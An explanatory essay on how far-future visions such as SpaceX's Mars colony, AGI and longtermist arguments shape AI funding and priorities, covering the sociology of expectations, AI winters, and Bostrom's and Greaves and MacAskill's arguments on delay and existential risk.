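# How long-term visions of the future shape funding, priorities and release decisions in AI development

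## What counts as a long-term vision shaping a decision?

In January 2026 the board of SpaceX, the American rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, one billion shares. He gets full ownership of them only if the company reaches certain market values and has also established a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The terms appear in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of its prospectus, which a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

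A long-term vision is a public account of a future decades or more away that someone offers as a reason to act now. For a long time, people who build or pay for a technology have often justified the cost by pointing to a future beyond their own lifetimes, such as cities in space or an end to disease. The question is when such accounts change where money and attention go, and whether present needs lose out as a result.

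Some visions promise abundance and others warn of catastrophe. SpaceX does both within a page, telling investors that life on a single planet exposes humanity to threats it cannot control and then promising an age of plenty. Its vision is also expansionist, meaning that humanity or its machines spread into space and use ever more energy and matter. The Mars colony fits that description, and so does the goal attached to a further 302 million of Musk's shares, which requires data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Many long-term visions are less expansionist. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises a late 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as describing a future in which science defeats most diseases and doubles the human lifespan, neither of which requires anyone to leave Earth.

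Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ, which can matter in contracts. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Some researchers fear that it would pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such risks are especially important to adherents of longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are a key moral priority. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Some of them expect AGI within years, but it still counts as a long-term vision when the reason they give for building or fearing it is the fate of humanity over the decades and centuries that follow.

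Near-term concerns are harms and needs that people face now or can expect within a few years, such as accidents, bias, fraud, job loss and pollution. Critics say long-term visions cause displacement, meaning that money, staff or attention goes to a long-term aim when it would otherwise have gone to a near-term concern. Long-term aims and near-term concerns do not always compete. SpaceX, for example, presents solar-powered data centres in orbit as an answer to the strain that AI already puts on power grids and the environment.

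### Visions, forecasts, plans and advertisements

A vision is easy to confuse with a forecast, a business plan or an advertisement, and the talk about Mars includes all of them.

The vision is SpaceX's stated mission of making life multiplanetary. It has no date, so nothing that happens in any particular year could prove it wrong. Gioino (2026) reports in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* that the company gave no timeline in its prospectus because the journey depends on new and unproven technologies. Ervine (2026) points out in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* that Musk's share award has no time limit either.

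A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability attached so that people can check it. According to Gioino, traders on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, give SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending humans to Mars by 2030. In 2031, anyone will be able to check whether it happened. A person can accept that forecast and still hold the vision without contradiction.

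Managers who write a business plan assign money and people to particular steps, and they have to answer for the steps they miss. SpaceX's aim of flying uncrewed cargo missions as early as 2028 fits this kind of plan. An advertisement, by contrast, is meant to sell something. Ervine found an artist's picture of life on Mars among the many colour photographs in the prospectus, though engineers don't need it and investors can't put a value on it. Gioino suspects the share award was also partly an advertisement, meant to stir up excitement before the company sold its shares.

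People can use the same words for several of these purposes. An engineer may join SpaceX because they believe a sentence about multiplanetary life, even if a bank uses the same sentence to sell shares. So the type of document is weak evidence of how a vision shaped a decision. To explain the decision, one has to find out who acted on the vision and what they would have done without it.

### When a vision becomes collective

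Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision that a whole group acts on. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined it in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, and initially tied it to national projects. As Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne recount in *Shaping the future*, Jasanoff redefined sociotechnical imaginaries in the pair's 2015 book *Dreamscapes of Modernity* as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". The people who hold such a vision share an understanding of a form of social life and order that advances in science and technology can bring about and that would support further advances.

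The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* states that an individual cannot have an imaginary. One person's vision becomes an imaginary when other people adopt it and start working to make it real. Companies can have imaginaries, and the examples include IBM and Apple. By this standard, Musk's private wish to see Mars settled would not count, but SpaceX's effort to build a rocket for that purpose probably does.

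A long-term vision can be both sincere belief and sales talk, since a minister or chief executive can want the future in question and also find it convenient. Imagined futures help to justify new investment in science and technology, and *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, treats them both as the ends of policy and as a means of making policy legitimate.

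Barkett also argues that once a group has settled on an imaginary, its members see it as a necessity rather than as one possible future among many. This matters a good deal for displacement, because the alternatives never come up and so nobody argues against them.

The concept has limits as a tool for explaining decisions. It covers desirable futures, so it fits visions of human extinction badly, even though fear can motivate funding just as hope can. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society recommends studying imaginaries with interpretive methods, which means paying close attention to how people describe the future and what they take for granted. Barkett concedes that this kind of close reading cannot establish whether an audience believed what it read. It is even less able to establish that a particular budget would have been smaller without the vision.

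### Four kinds of evidence

A decision-maker's own statement is the weakest evidence that a vision shaped a decision. An executive who announces that the company is building AI to cure disease may be giving the real reason, but outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether the executive believes it, because one who cared only about the share price would have cause to say the same thing. If the statement came before the decision, it does show that the vision was at least in circulation at the time, and outsiders can compare later conduct with it.

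Barkett takes up this objection in a comparison of Amodei's essay with one by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. A sceptic could read both essays as signals to the market and the state, in which talk of inevitability keeps valuations up and talk of humanity's welfare keeps regulators calm. Barkett accepts this reading but finds it incomplete, arguing that executives also gain their authority, and even form their interests, by telling such stories. That may well be true, but two essays cannot establish it, and a theory in which visions and interests create each other is very hard to test.

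A vision counts for more once it is written into a charter, a contract or a pay award, because lawyers have to define the terms, a board has to approve them, and a court may have to enforce them. This shows outsiders that the vision has become part of the organisation's rules, but not whether the rule changes anyone's behaviour. The SpaceX award shows why. It has fifteen blocks, and each vests only if the Mars colony is established and the company reaches a set market value, ranging from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. But Musk can already vote all one billion shares, at ten votes a share, whether or not the colony is ever established.

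A desire for control would explain the votes quite well. It would not explain the Mars condition, since shares tied to market value alone could have carried the same votes. For the condition itself one needs belief in the mission, or publicity, or some of each. The pay of SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, makes a useful contrast. In the same month the board changed the terms of four million of his share options so that they vest in step with the company's earnings from 2025 to 2029. (Some of his older options do depend on cutting the cost of reaching orbit, which would help a Mars colony and the satellite business alike.)

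Better evidence comes from budgets that move when the vision changes. If an organisation shifts money towards a vision the year after a new leader adopts it, and shifts the money back when a successor drops it, the vision probably made a difference. The timing of spending matters more than the totals, because almost any totals are compatible with a vision as broad as SpaceX's. SpaceX's accounts for 2025 show capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, such as data centres) of $12.7 billion for AI and $3.8 billion for space, although they include xAI retrospectively, as it was not yet part of SpaceX that year. A critic could conclude from these figures that Mars has become a sideline, but SpaceX tells investors that AI speeds up its mission, so it could claim both sums for Mars.

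Even if spending rises soon after an organisation adopts a vision, the vision may not be the cause. A competitor may have launched a product that year, or managers may have decided on the spending before they adopted the vision. Comparing the organisation with similar ones that never adopted the vision can help. If they raised their spending just as fast, the vision explains little of the increase.

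The strongest evidence that a vision shaped a decision is that the decision follows the vision and loses the decision-maker money, time or market position. For example, an AI developer might finish a model and then keep it from paying customers for fear of a catastrophe. It would give up revenue, which a company that was only pretending to care would be reluctant to do. The loss counts only if the decision-maker expected to end up worse off than under the best alternative. SpaceX spent $3.0 billion in 2025 on developing Starship, the rocket on which a Mars colony would depend, and its space division made an operating loss of $657 million. But Starship is also meant to launch new satellites for Starlink, the company's internet service, and SpaceX considers it the key to its long-term growth, so the spending looks like ordinary investment.

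Even a true loss does not show that the vision caused it. The developer in the example may have feared lawsuits, wanted to win regulators' trust, or worried about what hackers would do with the model next month, which is a near-term concern.

### Rival explanations

Profit is the most obvious alternative to a vision as the explanation for a decision. Ervine notes that SpaceX estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, and an investor who believed in even a small part of that figure could invest without any interest in Mars. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX cautions investors not to rely too heavily on estimates of future market size. If profit is the real cause, spending should follow expected returns and stop when those returns disappear, even if the vision remains inspiring.

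Competition can lead a company to spend more than it would like, or release a product sooner than it thinks wise, because another company is about to. Its decisions would then be expected to follow the competitor's moves. Similarly, governments pay for a technology so that an adversary does not get it first, and companies learn to appeal to that fear. There is a hint of this appeal in SpaceX's case for putting data centres in orbit, where the company points out that electricity generation grew about twice as fast in China as in the United States between 2023 and 2025.

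Another rival explanation is personal ambition, the wish for control, wealth or a place in history. SpaceX tells investors that Musk will be able to control the outcome of matters that need shareholder approval, and Ervine adds that only holders of a class of shares he controls can remove him. Ambition is the hardest rival explanation to separate from the vision, because a founder who sincerely believes he must lead humanity to Mars will want that control too.

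Several of these causes usually operate together, so looking for a single motive is unhelpful. It is more useful to ask whether the decision would have had the same outcome, size and date if nobody had held the vision.

### Why displacement needs a counterfactual

A critic who claims that a long-term vision displaced a near-term concern must also show how much the concern would have received if nobody had pursued the vision. Displacement is that amount minus what the concern did receive, provided that the difference went to the long-term aim.

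Suppose a company spends $100 million on preventing human extinction by AI and $10 million on preventing bias. If it would have spent $15 million on bias without its long-term vision, and the missing $5 million went to the work on extinction, the vision displaced $5 million of spending on bias. That figure does not depend on the size of the extinction budget. If the company would have spent $10 million on bias anyway, the vision displaced nothing. If it would have spent only $4 million, the vision increased spending on bias by $6 million.

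SpaceX argues that making access to space cheaper has allowed it to take on present problems such as the lack of internet access. Its satellite internet service, Starlink, had about 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026. It is unclear whether SpaceX needed its Mars vision to build Starlink, since a company that wanted only profit might have built it too.

Money spent on a long-term vision often would not have gone to present needs anyway. A shareholder who loses faith in a plan to settle Mars will probably buy other shares, and few would give the money to flood defences or a fraud squad. Displacement is more plausible when resources are fixed, as with a government's annual budget or a small research team's working hours, because more for one purpose means less for another. In those cases, evidence could include proposals that managers rejected, or a safety office that shrank in the year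 the long-term project grew.

Even a thorough search of this kind can miss something, for the reason Barkett gives. If everyone involved took the vision for granted, perhaps nobody proposed the more modest use of the money, and the archive will contain no rejected proposal. The lack of rejected proposals is therefore weak evidence that nothing was lost. It is not evidence of displacement either, so the critic still has to say who would have spent the money differently, and on what.

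## How does a promise about the far future bring in money today?

Firms and governments can support only some emerging technologies, and they have to choose early. *Competing expectations* (Bakker, 2011), a study of the hydrogen car, explains that price and performance cannot settle the choice because an early-stage technology has not yet shown how cheap or how good it can become. The people choosing therefore have to rely partly on what others tell them about its future.

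The sociology of expectations studies how claims about the future affect what people do in the present. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) consider expectations crucial to the momentum of many ventures in science and technology. Expectations are especially important before a product reaches the market, when it still needs funding but hasn't been shown to be useful.

### From a promise to a budget

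In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) studied a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. He mainly argues that people convert promises into requirements. He and Arie Rip set out the sequence in a 1998 paper quoted in *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021). An option becomes a technical promise, then a requirement to be achieved, and finally a necessity that technologists have to work on and others have to support.

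Suppose a company's chemists think a new membrane could one day make seawater drinkable at a tenth of the present cost. Their managers first have to accept the promise. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence* that such a promise can be very general, but the audience will dismiss it as unrealistic unless it has an understandable link to current research. The chemists have a small membrane that works in the laboratory, which is enough of a link.

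The board then announces cheap water as a company goal, and the promise becomes a requirement. The chemists now have to deliver the membrane, and the engineers in the pump division have to design pumps that fit it. Anyone who would rather work on something else has to explain how the company will reach its goal without the membrane.

The promise then protects the project's budget. Managers treat a bad result in the second year, which would end an ordinary project, as a reason to try another version. Van Lente found something similar at AKZO, where expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

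The protected budget makes the promise more likely to come true. By the fifth year, the company has twenty specialists and a pilot plant, while a competitor that never believed in the membrane has neither. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) calls expectations "generative" for this reason, meaning that they guide activities, attract interest and foster investment. Bareis and Katzenbach also quote this passage.

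The prophecy is only partly self-fulfilling, because money can fund more attempts but cannot change the chemistry. If the membrane cannot work, twenty specialists will spend more finding that out than two would have. By then the board may find it hard to stop, because it has staked its reputation on cheap water. Case studies can trace these steps from one meeting to the next, but they cannot show what the budget would have been without the promise.

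### Fictional expectations

The sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that careful people accept such promises because they have to put something in the place of knowledge. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) summarises his idea of "fictional expectations" as beliefs that fill the gap when people have to make economic decisions about an uncertain future.

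An expectation is fictional in this sense when it rests on an imagined future, and it may still turn out to be correct. A bank with records of a million car loans can estimate how many borrowers will default. An investor in nuclear fusion has no such records, so she pictures a working power station and acts as if the picture were roughly right. A single investor can hold an expectation of this kind, unlike a sociotechnical imaginary, which a group has to share.

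### How an unverifiable payoff can decide the allocation

Suppose this investor has $100 million and two projects to choose from. Project A is certain to return 1.5 times the stake. Project B has a 2% chance of returning 200 times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. Multiplying B's payoff by its probability gives an expected return of 4 times the stake. If she cares only about expected returns, she will put everything into B, despite a 98% chance of losing it all.

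B's founder then revises the pitch. He now thinks the technology will transform civilisation rather than a single industry, so he raises the payoff to 1,000 times the stake. He concedes that this is harder and cuts the chance of success to 0.5%. The expected return rises to 1,000 × 0.005, or 5 times the stake, so the project becomes more attractive even though he considers it only a quarter as likely to succeed.

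Nobody can check the founder's figures for B's payoff or its chance of success. With a payoff of 1,000, B beats A if its chance of success is above 0.15%, so it matters whether the true chance is 0.5% or 0.1%. Past projects are little help in telling which is right, and few technologies have even 200 precedents. If 200 similar projects had all failed, that would be unsurprising either way, since it would happen about 37% of the time if each had a 0.5% chance and about 82% of the time if each had a 0.1% chance. And if the investor insists on 0.1%, the founder can claim a payoff of 10,000 instead, which raises the expected return to 10. A's manager can't do this, because anyone can check A's return when it arrives.

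Whether A loses funding depends on the budget. If the investor could borrow cheaply, she would fund both projects, since A pays for itself. But suppose she has a fixed $100 million and divides it in proportion to expected returns. A then receives about $27 million under the first pitch and about $23 million under the second, a loss of $4 million although nothing about A has changed. If the founder claimed a payoff of 10,000 and kept the chance at 0.5%, A would receive less than $3 million. If A were a programme of repairs to existing power stations, the repairs would be displaced without anyone having decided that they were unimportant.

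Most investors do not reason quite like this, because they dislike the risk of losing everything and discount payoffs that arrive late. A venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies, can reduce the risk by backing many of them, but the delay still matters. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payoff of 1,000 times the investment in fifty years is worth only about 8.5 times the investment today. A 0.5% chance of that payoff is worth about four cents for each dollar invested, far worse than A.

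So for someone who intends to wait, a payoff in the far future is usually a bad reason to invest. It can still bring in money from people who do not intend to wait. An investor who expects to sell her shares in three years needs only a buyer who believes in the promise by then. (Some philosophers do the same multiplication with future lives in place of dollars, and they have no shares to sell.)

### Hype, disappointment and AI's own record

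This kind of belief can collapse before the buyer appears. The consulting firm Gartner popularised the "hype cycle", a curve that shows expectations of a new technology rising, giving way to disillusionment and then settling. The curve is a handy illustration, but it is weak as a theory. Belsunces Gonçalves cites researchers who consider it a folk theory, and others who find it inaccurate and too simple to guide decisions. The sociologist Nik Brown describes people in the life sciences as buffeted between hype and disappointment, but adds that this may be exaggerated.

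Investors in AI have twice stopped trusting researchers who had promised great results. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) dates these periods, known as "AI winters", to the mid-1970s and the early 1990s.

The turning point in Britain was a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill for the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university research. Lighthill concluded that AI had nowhere had the major impact its researchers had promised, and the council cut its support. Hirsch-Kreinsen finds that the criticism abroad hardly affected AI in West Germany, where researchers held their first organised meeting on the subject in Bonn in February 1975. A likely reason is that they had not yet made their own government any promises that could disappoint it.

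The next promises were commercial. In 1980 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told German colleagues that AI would have huge economic significance. He meant expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to problems such as medical diagnosis or mineral exploration. Two years later the Japanese government launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers suited to AI. It spent a little over 50 billion yen on the project in about a decade, or some $400 million at the exchange rate of the final years.

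The United States responded to the Japanese project in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to spend $600 million in the first five years on machine intelligence and its military uses, such as a self-driving vehicle. By 1993 it had spent about $1 billion. German policymakers were already interested in AI, but Hirsch-Kreinsen writes that the Japanese project directly prompted their involvement. Rivalry between states therefore explains a good part of the funding, and certainly its timing.

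Then the products failed to arrive. German businesses were slow to adopt expert systems, and by the end of the 1980s they had clearly gained less than they had expected. Companies sharply cut their own AI research and their funding for AI institutes, some of which struggled to survive. In the United States, DARPA shifted much of its effort from machine intelligence to faster computers. Japan's project ended without the commercial breakthrough its competitors had feared.

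The dream of a thinking machine was as inspiring in 1990 as it had been in 1982, but the prospect of useful products had faded. Galanos similarly concludes that the funders wanted industrial benefits or military technology and did not care about artificial brains. On this evidence, a long-term vision could help to win funding but could not sustain it for long when the nearer promises failed.

Some of the money still had a lasting effect. The German AI scientist Jörg Siekmann wrote in 1994 that the boom had left behind a research structure without equal in Europe. The institutes it paid for outlasted the promise they were founded on, and in the years after the crash German researchers returned to neural networks, the method behind today's AI. This is partly why Galanos dislikes the phrase "AI winter". AI is a bundle of applications, and people kept developing them when funding was scarce.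 The phrase also suggests that downturns return on their own, like seasons, when the causes were things like academic rivalry and international competition.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for a long-term form of overpromising in which people describe a transformation of civilisation in an undefined future. Such a promise is nearly impossible to verify in the present, which would make it less vulnerable to a crash. Ordinary hype centres on a particular product and depends on a sense that the opportunity is about to close. In deep hype, the opportunity stays open for much longer, and funders keep providing money for longer.

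AGI is the main example of a far-future promise that attracts money today. Belsunces Gonçalves examines statements by AI executives and investors and finds uncertainty about what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Each uncertainty makes the promise harder to disprove. A company whose insulin product fails to control blood sugar will struggle to recover, but a company working on AGI can drop one application and describe another. It can also say AGI is close when it wants investment and distant when somebody asks for results.

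The paper is theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves does not measure any effect on investment, and asserts but does not show that deep hype displaces near-term concerns such as algorithmic bias and environmental damage.

The account also fits its main example, AGI, less well than it first appears to. It treats the promised future as undefined, but several of the people it covers have given dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that people will still argue about whether AGI has arrived, since they disagree about what it is, and that seems right. A harder problem is that, as the paper acknowledges, AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. An investor impressed by a product with millions of paying users may not need the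 promise of AGI as well. If the products disappointed and investors stayed, that would suggest the promise was attracting the money. In the case of expert systems, the products disappointed and investors left.

### One story in four countries

Promises about AI have audiences beyond private investors. Bareis and Katzenbach compared AI strategy documents that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany published between 2017 and 2021. They found much the same story in all four countries, in which AI is a historic revolution that will come regardless, other countries are racing for it, and a nation that falls behind will lose prosperity and security. Yet the outcome is still uncertain in this story, so the nation needs leadership.

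Bareis and Katzenbach notice that the story is not quite consistent, because a leader can do little about a force that nobody can stop. It is still politically useful, because no one has to defend the decision to pursue AI if it is inevitable, and a government has grounds to fund and regulate it if its consequences are uncertain.

The futures differed widely. German ministers wrote about manufacturing and each citizen's self-determination. President Macron of France presented AI as a humanist project and warned against letting it become an instrument of control. The Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American industry and workers. The Chinese government hoped to maintain social stability by detecting changes in the public's mood early.

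Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help bring about the futures they describe when they attach funding and regulation to them, and that this may eventually lock a country into one path. This is the sequence van Lente described, with a state in place of a company. But Bareis and Katzenbach interpreted the rhetoric of the documents and did not test whether a grander story led to a larger budget. The four governments' stories were so similar that they could hardly explain why one government spent more than another. The stories might help explain why all four spent something, but so might each government's fear of the other three. The comparison cannot separate these causes, because the race is part of the story.

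### Coordination or salesmanship?

Shared expectations can serve a legitimate purpose. Hirsch-Kreinsen points out that innovation is risky, and that a common promise reduces the uncertainty, interests other people in the project and coordinates their work. Useful work might never start without such a promise.

Suppose a chip maker and a software company could each take in $30 million from a new kind of computer, but only if both invest $10 million. If just one invests, it loses its $10 million. Each company should invest only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will too. If each puts the chance at one in five, both stay out, although both would have profited from investing. A public promise can get the computer built by convincing each company that the other will invest, without deceiving anyone. The same promise could also lead them to build the wrong computer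 together, because each company bases its decision on what it expects the other to do.

A sceptic will say that this overstates the promise's influence. Perhaps the chip maker already wanted to sell chips and the government already wanted to beat a rival, and talk of the future merely describes those interests in more flattering language. Galanos's interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 support the sceptic. Many admitted that they often have to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds, and some tailor their research proposals to whatever governments are currently funding. In these cases, the money was available before the promise was made.

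The interviews only partly support the sceptic, however. A researcher who rewrites a proposal to suit a government's strategy may well end up doing different research. The vision behind the strategy can then change which projects are funded, even if the government would have spent the same amount on AI without that vision.

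## Which arguments put the far future ahead of present needs?

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated that more than ten trillion people lose the chance to exist for every second that humanity delays settling space. Some writers conclude from estimates like this that we should build powerful technology as fast as possible, while others would rather wait until it is safe.

### The cost of a second's delay

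Bostrom begins *Astronomical Waste* (2003) by observing that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people living good lives. Until one exists, the energy is permanently lost.

His estimate of the loss covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time (a 1 followed by 23 zeros). If each life lasts a century, every second of delay means the loss of over ten trillion lives. His larger estimate counts computer simulations of human minds instead of biological people. He assumes that a computer powered by one star could carry out 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a brain takes about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. The loss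 is then about 10²⁹ lives a second.

The other premises are ethical. The future people must have lives worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption for a civilisation able to settle so many stars. An extra happy life must also add about the same value whether or not trillions of others already exist, and whether it is lived today or in a million years. Someone who accepts all the premises might conclude that speeding up technology is better than almost any other good deed, since bringing settlement forward by one second would create more lives than any charity has ever saved.

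### Why Bostrom chose caution

Bostrom rejects that conclusion because humanity might never settle space. A delay removes a small piece from the start of a very long future, while extinction removes all of it.

If the usable future lasts T years, humanity has a probability p of reaching it, and settlement starts d years late, the expected value is proportional to p × (T − d). If T is one billion years and p is 99%, raising p to 100% is worth a delay of ten million years, because 100% of 990 million years equals 99% of a billion. If p starts at 50%, the same one-point increase is worth a delay of nearly twenty million years. Bostrom estimates that one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, given that galaxies last for billions.

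People can delay technology for years or decades, but not for ten million years. On these figures, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of settlement by one in 100 million. The number of lives lost per second doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from extinction equally. Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, to concentrate on reducing existential risk.

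Many readers have remembered the conclusion and forgotten the original meaning of the title. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, observes that writers now often use the phrase for the loss from failed expansion, when Bostrom meant the loss from delayed expansion. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.)

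### Strong longtermism and the price of a bednet

Bostrom addresses his argument mainly to utilitarians. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions, and they directly compare benefiting the far future, which begins about a century from now, with helping people alive today. They claim that in the most important decisions we face, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

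Greaves and MacAskill answer the obvious objection that an action's effects fade over time. They argue that some effects persist because the world can enter lasting states. Extinction is one, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Another is a world under the permanent control of a superintelligence, whether it seized power itself or a dictator left it in charge.

Their benchmark for present needs is distributing insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000. They compare this with three ways of reducing the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. For AI safety, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, or one in a trillion for each $100. They multiply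 this reduction by the expected number of future beings, using three estimates. The smallest assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that machines never become conscious.

| Use of $100 | Lives gained if 10²⁴ are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
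| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population, bednets are more cost-effective than asteroid detection and slightly more cost-effective than pandemic preparation. AI safety is still 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets, so on that estimate the case for prioritizing the far future depends entirely on AI safety, for which they concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists.

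If a foundation moved $1 billion from bednets to AI safety, it would give up saving about 250,000 lives, at the rate Greaves and MacAskill use. By their own cautious figures, the money would have a 99.999% chance of preventing no catastrophe. They would still recommend the move, because preventing one would save so many future lives that even a 0.001% chance outweighs the loss. They apply the same reasoning to a graduate choosing between careers in development economics and AI safety research.

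Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim to the next dollar in a world that spends very little on risks to the far future. They are unsure whether it would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and a small set of choices. A health minister dividing a fixed budget between hospitals may not face any of those choices. The case also needs future wellbeing to count almost as much as present wellbeing. If a life counts for 1% less with each year that passes, a life a thousand years from now is worth about one 20,000th of a life today, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument.

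### Delay as the harm

Bostrom's case for caution works only if going more slowly makes survival more likely. Otherwise, delay brings losses with no gain in safety. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects the premise that slowing down is safer. He claims that slowing AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented, such as those from car crashes and pandemics, and he calls these deaths a form of murder. He also lists existential risk among the ideas he considers enemies.

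Effective accelerationism, a more expansionist movement, formed online in 2022. Its founders, who include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, hold that the universe favours civilisations that capture ever more energy, and that people should help this process. They profess no special loyalty to biological life, which changes a second premise, about what is worth preserving. If machines can carry on everything that matters, human extinction would not be the loss that Bostrom described.

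By Bostrom's arithmetic, a ten-year delay is justified if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by even one in 100 million. Anyone who accepts this would need extraordinary confidence to hold Andreessen's position, even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely. Andreessen would have to show that waiting doesn't reduce the risk at all, or that it increases it. Waiting could increase the risk, for example if a pause let a reckless government build the technology first. But that is a claim about politics and needs evidence, which the deaths AI might prevent don't provide.

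### The interests of people alive today

Bostrom had noticed another argument for developing technology quickly in 2003. Some philosophers hold person-affecting views, on which we have duties to people who exist or will exist anyway, but no duty to bring extra happy people into existence. On such a view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people now living, by perhaps forty years each on average. He compared that loss with poverty, hunger and disease, and thought existential risk would be very important but other problems would still matter. But if people alive today had even a small chance of living long enough to enjoy an advanced civilisation, reaching it sooner would matter a great deal to them.

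In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk of death from launching a superintelligence people now alive could accept and still gain life expectancy. He assumes that they have forty years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing. Everyone would then have a healthy 20-year-old's yearly risk of death, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

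The 97% figure is a break-even point for average lifespan. Most people would not accept that risk, and Bostrom observes that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His later models account for this risk aversion, for impatience, and for the possibility that safety research reduces the danger while people wait.

Whether to launch advanced AI now or wait depends on how quickly waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe and how quickly people die before they can benefit. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's simplest timing formula gives a wait of about nine years when the risk starts at 50%, about eight months when it starts at 20%, and no wait when it starts at 10%.

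These results lean towards haste because the formula assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 1% of humanity a year. At a steady 0.8%, the same formula would give a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer is probably lower than eleven years, since the people now alive are getting older and their death rate will rise, but eight months looks too short.

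Bostrom's 2003 argument and his 2026 model both assume that delay can make AI safer, but they differ in whose interests count, which can reverse the conclusion. A ten-year delay that reduces extinction risk by one percentage point is an excellent choice in the 2003 argument, because the benefit is a million times greater than the loss from waiting. It is a terrible choice in the 2026 model, because over a fifth of the people now alive would die during the delay.

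Bostrom's practical summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because they can learn most about safety from the real system. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is partly fair, because in many of the paper's models the best date for AGI is earlier than the default. But an accelerationist like Andreessen would be unlikely to welcome the pause. Bostrom also says the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, and in a preface to the online version he says he set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, from which a different date might be best.

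### Will the future be long enough?

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the arithmetic behind the case for prioritizing the far future. He points out that preventing extinction this century does not guarantee humanity a billion more years, since something else may kill everyone in the next century or the one after.

If the risk is 10% in every century, a civilisation can expect to last about ten centuries. Removing one percentage point of risk from the present century is then worth 1% of 1,000 years, or ten years, not ten million. Removing this century's risk entirely would gain only a hundred years. This is awkward for people who think humanity is in great danger, because a higher continuing risk means there is less to gain by surviving the next disaster.

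Thorstad also objects to the population figures. The largest totals assume that people will fill all the space available, but birth rates in rich countries have fallen as people have become better off.

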